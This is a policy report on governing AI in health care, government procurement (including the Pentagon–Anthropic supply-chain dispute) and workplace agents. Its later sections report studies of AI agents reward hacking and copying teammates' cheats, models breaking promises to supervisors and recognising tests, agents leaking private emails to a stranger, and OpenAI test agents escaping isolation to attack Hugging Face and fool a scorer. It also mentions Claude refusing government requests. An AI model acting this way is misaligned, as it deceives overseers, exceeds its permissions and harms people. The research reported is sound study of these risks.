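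An AI model may do well on a test and still not help the people who use it. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* discusses a randomised study of more than 1,200 people by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute. Given descriptions of medical problems, the AI models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so only about a third of the time, no better than people without them. The users often left out important details or didn't follow the advice. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a licensing exam would need to include real patients.

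The result goes out of date when the AI is updated. The Utah agreement counts patients but doesn't require the count to restart when Doctronic changes its AI. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, now that reviewers have found it too cautious. If the AI approved every request that reviewers thought it had referred needlessly, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. The extra approvals would come from the cases where it had been least sure, and the 91% agreement rate wouldn't cover them. Doctors also change after their exams, but rarely so suddenly. The FDA's advance plans for updating devices would be a better model than a medical licence.

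Suspension is also harder to use against an AI system than against a doctor. When a board suspends a family doctor, perhaps 2,000 patients have to find another one. If a system renews prescriptions for five million people, suspending it sends them all back at once to the clinics it was meant to relieve. A regulator would therefore hesitate to suspend it, and the company would know this.

But the mistakes would be easier to find and stop. Suppose a doctor misses a particular drug interaction once in 10,000 renewals. At 2,000 renewals a year, she makes that mistake about once in five years, and probably nobody sees a pattern. An AI with the same fault that handles five million renewals a year makes it 500 times a year. A state that collected those records could spot the problem within weeks. It could then remove one drug from the list, as Utah's AI office proposed for flecainide, and let the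 other renewals continue, which is a more precise remedy than any a board can apply to a doctor.

Discipline is the weakest part of the comparison, because taking away a licence can't punish software. The penalty has to fall on a person or a company. Utah can end Doctronic's permission, which would hurt the company, but the state also promised not to discipline the doctors whose names appear on AI renewals if they rely on the system and don't deal with the patient. A patient can sue, but Richard Anderson, who runs a large malpractice insurer, warns in Medical Economics' *When AI practices medicine, who gets sued?* that courts have almost no precedent for holding AI accountable. In practice, they would probably seek to hold the company responsible.

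In the second and third phases, the pharmacist would normally be the only licensed person to see a renewal before the patient takes the drug. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, by the law firm Quarles, asks how the pharmacist's own legal duty to check prescriptions applies when an AI made the decision. Utah waived the rules for Doctronic and its doctors, but the agreement gives pharmacists no similar protection.

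## Government purchasing and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Utah waived its own rules so that an AI could renew prescriptions. A government that buys AI for its own offices can go further and write its rules into the contract. US agencies do this using purchasing procedures designed for office software and consultants. In 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, which also wanted some rules in the contract.

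### Software or a service

An agency that wants AI to sort its mail can buy it as commercial software. It then normally accepts the company's standard licence, unless the terms conflict with federal law or don't meet the agency's needs. An AI licence usually comes with a usage policy, which lists things the customer may not do with the product. The agency often buys through a reseller or a cloud company, so it may have no contract with the developer.

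The agency can also hire a contractor to sort the mail. The contract describes the result, such as 98% of letters reaching the right office within a day. A government employee inspects the work, and if it is poor, the agency can withhold payment or have the contractor redo it. The contractor can use clerks, AI or both unless the contract forbids it.

The same model could sort the letters under a licence or a service contract. With a licence, the agency decides how its staff use the model but has little influence over what the developer built. If the agency buys a service instead, it can insist on the result but may not know that a model is involved.

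### The budget office's memoranda

On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued two memoranda on AI. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, covers how they buy it.

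The strictest duties in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions that can materially affect a person's rights or safety (Jordan 2025, *Accelerating Federal AI*). The agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who oversee it. It must also offer people a remedy or an appeal and stop using a system that doesn't comply, according to National Law Review. An agency can waive these requirements, but it must report the waiver to OMB and publish it (JD Supra, *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*).

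The purchasing memorandum covers a contract from market research to closeout. Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* lists performance monitoring and protection against dependence on one vendor among its subjects. Suppliers may not train their commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies are also supposed to keep testing a system after they buy it and to have the supplier warn them before adding new AI features. Banks have far less power to get such a warning from an AI developer.

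The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that when AI guidance is added to the ordinary purchasing rules, agencies and suppliers struggle to tell when to assess the risks. An agency that assesses them after signing a contract has lost its best chance to change the terms.

Neither memorandum covers national security systems, such as those that command forces or form part of a weapon. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, required every Pentagon contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use", according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit that followed. In March the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a similar clause that would let agencies use a supplier's AI for any lawful government purpose. Developers'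 usage policies had set narrower limits.

### How the dispute unfolded

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Pentagon staff also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

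In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written for, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. According to Michael, Anthropic also said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational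 decision chain".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The Pentagon was threatening to treat Anthropic either as too dangerous to buy from or as too important to do without. Amodei refused on 26 February, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

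The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that needed time up to six months. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

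Hegseth had relied on two laws. Anthropic challenged the designation under the first in a federal court in California. It challenged the designation under the second in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, where that law requires such challenges to be filed. The California court temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. The appeals court declined to do the same on 8 April, stressing that the country was in an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

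### Two courts

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. The government's only justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The government had backed away from this claim by the time of the ruling. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it can't reach, change or shut down a model once it has delivered it, or see what the Pentagon types into it. A delivered model doesn't change by itself, and to update it Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before approving.

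The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining claim was that Anthropic itself was untrustworthy, and its evidence was mostly that the company had criticised the Pentagon in the press. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She noted that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from another company.

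On 25 September the appeals court reached the opposite result by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority was more concerned with what Anthropic had built into Claude before delivery than with what it could do to Claude afterwards. The company trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document that sets out values such as balancing helpfulness against harm. The majority wrote that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

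Both courts had evidence about such incidents, and the California record makes them look less serious. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, questioned a use of Claude during a military operation. Nobody identified any step Anthropic took to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection. The appeals court gave more weight to the resulting doubt about whether Claude would perform when needed.

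| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| The law | A procurement law on military systems, covering sabotage by "an adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covering acts by "any person" |
| Anthropic's influence over Claude | None after delivery | Restrictions built in before delivery |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
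| Anthropic's chance to respond | Too little, too late | Fair |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. One law refers to an "adversary", which an American company that has cleared a security review is not obviously. The 2018 law refers to a "person", which such a company certainly is. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that a person may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt" its use. Anthropic argued that these words describe hostile acts. The majority relied on dictionary definitions, in which "manipulate" can mean to operate skilfully and "deny" can mean to decline to allow. Under this reading, the company's motive is irrelevant.

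Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deception by "nefarious actors". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes a similar argument from Congress's statements of purpose. The history strongly supports this argument, but the majority also has a strong case based on the text, because "any person" is broader than the older law's wording and Congress presumably knew that.

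On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive. In California, the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

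Congress may settle the point first. A defence bill it was considering in July would bar the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of a hearing in the California case. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts under the 2018 law.

### A program that declines work

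A spreadsheet calculates whatever its user enters, whether for a payroll or a bomb. Its licence may forbid some uses, but a user who ignores it only breaches a contract, and the program keeps running. Lin found that the two disputed limits on Claude were also purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. If Claude is ordinary software, the dispute was about licence terms, and the normal response is to buy a different product. An article in Lawfare, a legal news site, points out that the government's ordinary powers already let it leave a supplier.

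Claude also differs from a spreadsheet in that its training leads it to decline some requests even when the licence allows them. Anthropic can list a few of these, such as requests for help making biological weapons, but probably not all, because a model that has learned general values applies them to situations its developer never considered.

A shipyard can also turn down an order, and an engineer who objects to a project can resign. Once the engineer leaves, his judgement no longer affects the work, and the Pentagon hires someone else. A developer's judgement stays in the delivered model and affects every answer, even if the company has no further contact with the customer. This is the best part of the majority's argument, and Lin's finding that Anthropic could not access the model after delivery doesn't refute it.

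Soldiers and military lawyers also use their consciences at work, and a soldier has a duty to refuse a plainly illegal order. The Pentagon accepts this partly because it selected and trained those people and can discipline them. In Claude's case, a private company did the selecting and training.

Whether such influence is a safeguard or a security risk depends on who the buyer thinks should decide. Nobody at the Pentagon objected to a model that won't help a user make nerve gas. But suppose a Chinese developer sold the Pentagon a model that left Taiwan's government out of its intelligence summaries. The developer might sincerely call this a safeguard against misinformation, while American officials would call it a supply-chain risk. The majority's reading of the law handles this case more easily than a reading that requires bad intent, because the Pentagon wouldn't have to prove what the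 developer intended.

The majority's reading is too broad because it also covers ordinary commercial restrictions. If an agency buys a drawing program for 500 computers and it won't open on the 501st, the seller has "denied" the product's function in the dictionary sense, even though it set the limit openly and for an ordinary commercial reason. Henderson similarly objected that any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction becomes a risk once the Pentagon finds the restriction unreasonable.

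CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could deter commercial companies from working with the military.

The law also requires the Secretary to find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" before excluding a supplier. The older law has the same requirement, and Lin found nothing in the record about what other measures the Pentagon had considered. It could have declined the contract, bought from a competitor or kept Claude away from weapons. The Justice Department told the California court that the designation under the older law would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a briefing by the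 law firm Wiley. This gap is odd, because someone who expected sabotage would worry about code written by Claude at least as much as about its refusals.

At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the talk of a remote off switch and said the Pentagon still had a concern: "The model is unpredictable." Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer stressed trust and the "very real prospect of new red lines". Unpredictability is a real problem, but it affects every supplier's models. A rule that excluded Claude for this reason would also exclude the competitors the Pentagon was buying from.

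New restrictions are a better reason for worry, although the Pentagon was well placed to deal with them. It had a fixed version of the model on systems that Anthropic couldn't reach, and nobody could force it to install the next one. Before installing a new version, it could test it on a few thousand requests resembling its real work, as a bank can with a refund agent, and the result would stay valid for as long as it kept that version. But such a test wouldn't reveal a refusal triggered by a situation nobody had thought to include, and it can miss a model that complies but does the work badly.

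The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government, replies that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology is a risk to operations even if there is no sabotage. It also argues that only officials accountable to the public should set the terms of war. Most people would agree with this second point, which is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms but a weaker reason to penalise the company for offering them.

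People on both sides have often treated the two restrictions as moral positions, and Anthropic encouraged this by calling them essential to its founding purpose. But the restrictions also described the limits of the product. Anthropic's usage policy described the forbidden applications as ones "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". The maker of an X-ray tool does the same when it limits its software to adults, and hospitals don't accuse it of seeking a veto over how they treat children.

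American doctors may prescribe a drug for a purpose its maker never tested, and they take responsibility for the result. A contract could similarly record that the developer had not tested its model for autonomous weapons and let the Pentagon use it for that purpose at its own risk. Neither side seems to have tried this compromise. Anthropic might still have refused, since it had moral as well as technical objections.

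An "any lawful use" clause removes the limit and the information that came with it. If a plain warning in a contract can lead to a ban, a developer has a reason to keep quiet about its model's weaknesses. It could also move its restrictions from the contract into the model's training, where they would be harder for the customer to see.

### Decisions that officials must make themselves

AFPI's argument about who decides on war resembles an old federal purchasing rule that bars agencies from contracting out "inherently governmental" functions. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines these as functions so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. Standard examples include commanding troops, prosecuting criminals, awarding government contracts, and using official discretion in ways that significantly affect a person's life, liberty or property.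 Contractors may still gather information and give advice.

Cases are difficult when the advice amounts to the decision. Under a 2011 policy letter from OMB's procurement policy office, an agency can break the rule if the contractor's part is so extensive, or its work so close to the final product, that it effectively pre-empts the official's judgement, even if the official signs everything.

A hypothetical official who decides disability benefit claims needs about 25 minutes to read a file properly, so she can decide about 17 in a seven-hour day. If her agency gives her an AI system that reads each file and drafts a decision, and she then signs 120 a day, she has three and a half minutes for each claimant.

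If a contractor's analysts had drafted those 120 decisions, an auditor would have good reason to invoke the 2011 letter. With the AI, the answer may depend on how the agency bought it, even though claimants get the same drafts from the same model either way. If the agency hired a company to process claims and the company used AI, a contractor is doing the work and the rule applies. If the agency bought a licence and the official runs the program herself, there is no contractor to pre-empt her, because formally she is a federal employee using a tool, like a calculator.

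Agencies have also let formulas settle such questions for decades. Since the late 1970s the Social Security Administration has used tables that direct a disability finding based on a claimant's age, education, work experience and physical capacity. The Supreme Court upheld the tables in 1983, and few people would say that they usurped anyone's authority. But officials wrote and published the tables, so a claimant can find the row used in her case and argue that it was the wrong one. A model's criteria come from a supplier's training, and neither the claimant nor the official can look them up.

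So the ban as written probably doesn't cover the licensed version, although its purpose does. The AI memorandum, M-25-21, comes closer to covering it, because its test is whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, and a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. But the memorandum doesn't forbid the arrangement. It requires testing, oversight and a way to appeal, and the agency can waive these requirements.

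An agency could test whether the official or the AI is making the decisions. A high rate of agreement between them proves little, because if the AI is good, the official might agree with it 99% of the time even after reading every file carefully. The agency could instead mix 50 files with deliberately wrong drafts into the roughly 2,500 she signs in a month, and remove them before any letters are sent. Catching 45 would show that she is making the decisions, but if she catches only five, the AI is making them, and the agency should give her fewer files or admit that it has automated the job.

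The appeals court noted that Claude could be deployed to pick out a target, decide that the conditions for attack are met and launch the weapon. A contractor's employee could not lawfully do that job, but a model can, because the law treats it as part of a weapon that a commander chose to use. Pentagon policy since 2012 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves open how much is appropriate. Both Anthropic and the Pentagon were defending the principle behind the ban on contracting out. Anthropic's restriction would have stopped the Pentagon from delegating such decisions to its model, and the Pentagon objected that a private company was taking a decision that belonged to the government.

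### A consultant's unseen assistant

Governments also receive AI-generated work they didn't ask for. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist and attributed an invented quotation to a Federal Court judge.

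In October Deloitte supplied a corrected version, in which it disclosed for the first time that it had used a generative AI model in part of the work. It also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, reportedly a little under A$100,000. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. The model ran on the department's own cloud account, so the government had supplied the tool, but its reviewers did not know what the tool had written.

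The rules for contractors worked only in part. The department knew whom to hold responsible, and Deloitte, unlike the model, had money to return and a reputation to protect. But inspection failed. The department accepted and published the report, and the errors came to light because an outsider happened to know the field well enough to doubt the references. As in the lawyers' court filings, invented sources revealed that AI had been used. If the model had instead misread how the penalty system worked, and the report had stated the mistake confidently, there would have been no invented source to alert readers.

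M-25-22 advises US agencies to consider requiring contractors to disclose their use of AI. Disclosure would have helped the Australian reviewers, who might have checked the footnotes. It will help less as AI becomes routine, because readers can't use a notice that appears on every report to decide which ones to check closely. Agencies could ask for more specific information in their contracts, such as the name of the person who checked each main finding and the evidence that person used.

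## Evidence on how AI agents differ from people and ordinary software

The Australian government recovered part of the fee it paid Deloitte for a report, but it could not have recovered anything from the model that helped write it. That is one reason Kolt doubts that the usual means of controlling human agents, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well on software.

AI agents are also hard to monitor because they can work faster than anyone can follow, and some of their work, such as running an online shop, has no agreed measure of quality. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who see a "basic tautological challenge" in having people check a system that a firm bought because it does the job better than people do. A firm can use other AI systems to do the checking, but they have similar weaknesses to the agents they check.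 When monitoring does find a problem, somebody still has to act on it.

An employer can enforce rules on a human agent by dismissing her, taking her to court or damaging her reputation, but only dismissal has an obvious equivalent for an AI agent. Kolt expects even dismissal to be expensive once a firm depends on the agent. A developer could try to make penalties matter by giving the agent a wish to stay free, but the agent would then have a reason to resist being switched off.

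*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) reaches a similar conclusion from US agency law. It describes AI agents that gave a stranger 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and Social Security numbers because the stranger called the request urgent. In another case, an agent noted that it should ask its owner first, then did what the stranger wanted anyway. A broker who betrays a client has usually been promised something, but nobody had bribed these agents, so a rule against taking bribes would not have helped.

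In recent experiments, AI agents that had read the rules and could do the work honestly sometimes cheated. This complicates Kolt's point that agents often fail because they can't do the task.

### Rules that every agent had read

Staff rules are based on the assumption that a person who knows a rule and could be punished for breaking it will mostly follow it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested something close to this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. "Reward hacking" means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

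Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish the task properly. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the fault. Writing code to produce the test's wrong answer counted as cheating.

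Some agents worked alone. Others could open a shared record of their teammates' work, in which an automatic check had marked each piece as accepted or rejected. The results below come from several experiments on one OpenAI model:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
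| An accepted cheat, plus a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat's author | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat with no mark, plus a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, plus the same warning | 82% |

The audit note is the closest thing here to a test of deterrence. In that experiment, 96% of the agents copied the cheat without the note, and 68% still copied it when the note told them a colleague had just been caught. The penalty may not have caused any of the drop, because the note also told agents that the cheat no longer counted as accepted work, and Vaid didn't test the two messages separately.

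The agents did respond to other signals. In another experiment, 61 of 80 cheated when they saw one cheating teammate and no warning. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. A warning had much less effect if it came after the automatic check had accepted the cheat. Vaid compares this with research showing that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. So Kolt seems to be right that fines won't work directly, but employers can still influence these agents, sometimes with methods they already use to manage staff. Vaid didn't give the task to human programmers, so the experiments can't show that people would have behaved better.

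Anyone who sets targets should worry that 30 of 68 agents cheated when they worked alone and had read a single sentence saying that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an empty team record and no explanation of how the system accepted work, 4 of 68 cheated.

The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times that it saw an accepted cheat, so its true rate of cheating in that situation is probably below 3.5%. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a good result in one setting may not hold in another.

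All of these experiments used programming tasks, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem, while on another all 3,055 agents followed the rule. We therefore can't use these percentages to predict how a bank's agents will behave. But many workplaces have a similar setup. A bank's refund agent may read notes on earlier complaints, and some of those notes may come from an agent that closed a case without checking the fee. If the bank's software marked that case as resolved, the refund agent has an example to copy.

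### What a passed test shows

Software rules, by contrast, assume that a fixed version will keep behaving as it did when tested. Vaid's results weaken that assumption. The same model with the same instructions cheated in 7% of cases when working alone and 94% when working among badly behaved agents. Testing one agent by itself would have revealed only the 7% rate. Change control would also have missed the difference, because the notes the model was reading had changed but the software had not.

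*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines a deeper problem with tests. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developer wants or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, both kinds of model act identically, so no ordinary test can tell them apart.

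The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what the model believed the grader rewarded. They made two copies of the same model and trained each further on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who cared most about honesty. The other described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who cared most about finishing the task. Both copies then got a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, although using it was the way to finish the task.

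The experiment used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% if they said the grader wanted honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap widened from 16 percentage points to 78 as training went on.

These versions had not been through safety training, and the released o3 had, so the 87% rate of broken promises is not a good estimate for commercial products. The invented documents may also have made honesty more prominent than usual. In the researchers' wider set of programming tests, the model sided more with its grader as training continued, clearly on some tests and weakly on others. Good results are also hard to interpret in workplaces. If a refund agent handles the bank's old complaints correctly, it may be following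 the policy, or it may have learned what tests tend to reward. Højmark and colleagues also show a hand-picked example in which a newer model, GPT-5.5, recognised one of their setups as a test and chose its answer accordingly.

This is the strongest recent evidence that behaviour changes between versions of a model, though it compares stages of training, not products. An older study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared products by giving the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%. The share of the model's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version had started adding formatting marks around the code. A human reader would hardly notice these marks, but they would break a program that fed the answers straight into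 another program.

Critics fairly replied that the June version had changed but hadn't necessarily become less able. Even so, the change may cause trouble for a firm that has built a product on the old behaviour. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so the exact figures are out of date. The test is still useful, and any firm can repeat it by running the same set of questions through each new version.

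### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well its models could attack software. Each agent had its own task and was supposedly isolated from the others. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to complete by the permitted method. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and over the following days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

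The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI reading the messages and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned.

The agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get it to pass tasks they had not properly solved. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as wrong and outside their assignment. They joined because it might help the group cheat and because they tended to help other agents. Some accepted that they would probably fail their own task to collect information for the rest. This is the opposite of the selfish behaviour that designers of bonus schemes usually worry about.

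In this case, one agent handed out hundreds of assignments and others passed the work on, whereas a firm that supervises agents one by one assumes that each is a separate worker. OpenAI later said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

This evidence supports only limited conclusions. The main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell. OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards for the test, which was about hacking. Most of the launched agents never joined in, though many of them may never have found the others. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, wrote in a short summary that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

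The conditions that set it off are more ordinary. A company may give its agents a target that some of them can't meet, an automatic check of whether they have met it, and a shared system that all of them can write to. About 5% of the agents involved were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, although OpenAI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking for the test.

The investigation also bears on the contractor analogy, because outsourcing rules depend on a customer or regulator being able to inspect the supplier. METR got far more access than any bank examiner gets to an AI developer. Even so, OpenAI set the dates covered, the two sides agreed in advance which questions the investigation would answer, and OpenAI could remove confidential details. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. They praised OpenAI's cooperation, but a less cooperative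 supplier could have withheld nearly all of the information METR received.

### A hundred clerks and a hundred copies

Firms usually run many copies of an AI agent, so a comparison with staff should be between many copies and many clerks.

Suppose a hundred banks each employ a clerk to handle disputed fees, and each clerk gets 1% of cases wrong, independently of the others. Another hundred banks use copies of one AI model with the same error rate, and for simplicity, the copies always give the same answer to the same complaint. Then a change in card fees causes an unusual kind of complaint, which reaches all two hundred banks on the same day.

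| Outcome for that complaint | 100 clerks | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong decisions | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody gets it wrong | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that more than five get it wrong | About 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all 100 get it wrong | Practically zero | 1 in 100 |

On average, the AI copies perform exactly as well as the clerks, so a regulator who looked only at averages would have no reason to prefer either. The copies are much more likely to get through the day without a mistake, but they sometimes all fail at once, which is called correlated failure.

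The difference also affects how mistakes are discovered. A customer who complains to a clerk's colleague has a 99% chance of reaching someone who decides correctly, but a second copy of the model would repeat the mistake. Each of the hundred banks that use the model sees only its own wrong decision, which looks like part of an ordinary 1% error rate. Only someone who could see all the banks' decisions would notice that they had made the same mistake.

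A supervisor of AI agents should therefore sample many different kinds of complaint. If she reads a hundred copies' answers to the same complaint, she learns almost nothing after the first, though she would learn something about each of a hundred clerks by reading one file from each. She has to correct a fault in the copies only once, whereas she might have to explain a badly written rule to every clerk.

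Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes. A model can answer the same question differently at different times, which makes its errors less uniform. Clerks aren't fully independent either, since they may have learned from the same manual.

Using different models protects against shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on two public sets of test questions and a job-applicant screening task. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so random wrong answers would have matched about a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

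Exam questions are a limited guide to how models handle refunds or prescriptions, and the models tested predate the current ones. The study still weakens a standard answer to supplier concentration, which is to keep a second supplier in reserve. Having a second developer protects a bank well against an outage, but that developer's model may make the same wrong decision as the first. Vaid's experiments give some reason for optimism, since Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule where several other models usually didn't. To look for such differences, a firm has to test the models side by side on its own work.

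### How well people catch AI's mistakes

Nearly every rule in the earlier cases ends with a person checking the AI's work. Gaube and colleagues distinguish several things this person might achieve. The person might take over when the system fails, or spot and overrule its errors. In the best case, the person and the AI do better together than either would alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks. Where the AI was stronger than the person, adding the person tended to make the results worse, which is a problem for rules that add a person as a safeguard.

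People find it particularly hard to disagree with a confident suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues (*Radiology*, 2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 45%. The experiment was small, and the suggestions were wrong more often than a good product's would be. But a product that is seldom wrong gives its users less practice in catching errors, so people may not get better at checking AI as it improves.

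Regulators could require firms to test their human checkers, but Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, explain why this is difficult. The EU's AI Act expects overseers to remain aware of their tendency to trust machines too much. An auditor can easily record that overseers were told about this tendency, but measuring whether they catch errors requires an experiment, such as putting deliberately wrong drafts in an official's pile. Experiments take money and expertise, and the results may not apply to another office. Langer and colleagues also ask how often to repeat the experiments, for instance after an AI update or a change of staff, and the law doesn't settle this.

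Software engineering has the best data on how human checking changes when AI speeds up the work, because programmers record who reviewed each change. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year, and the company met it in ten months.

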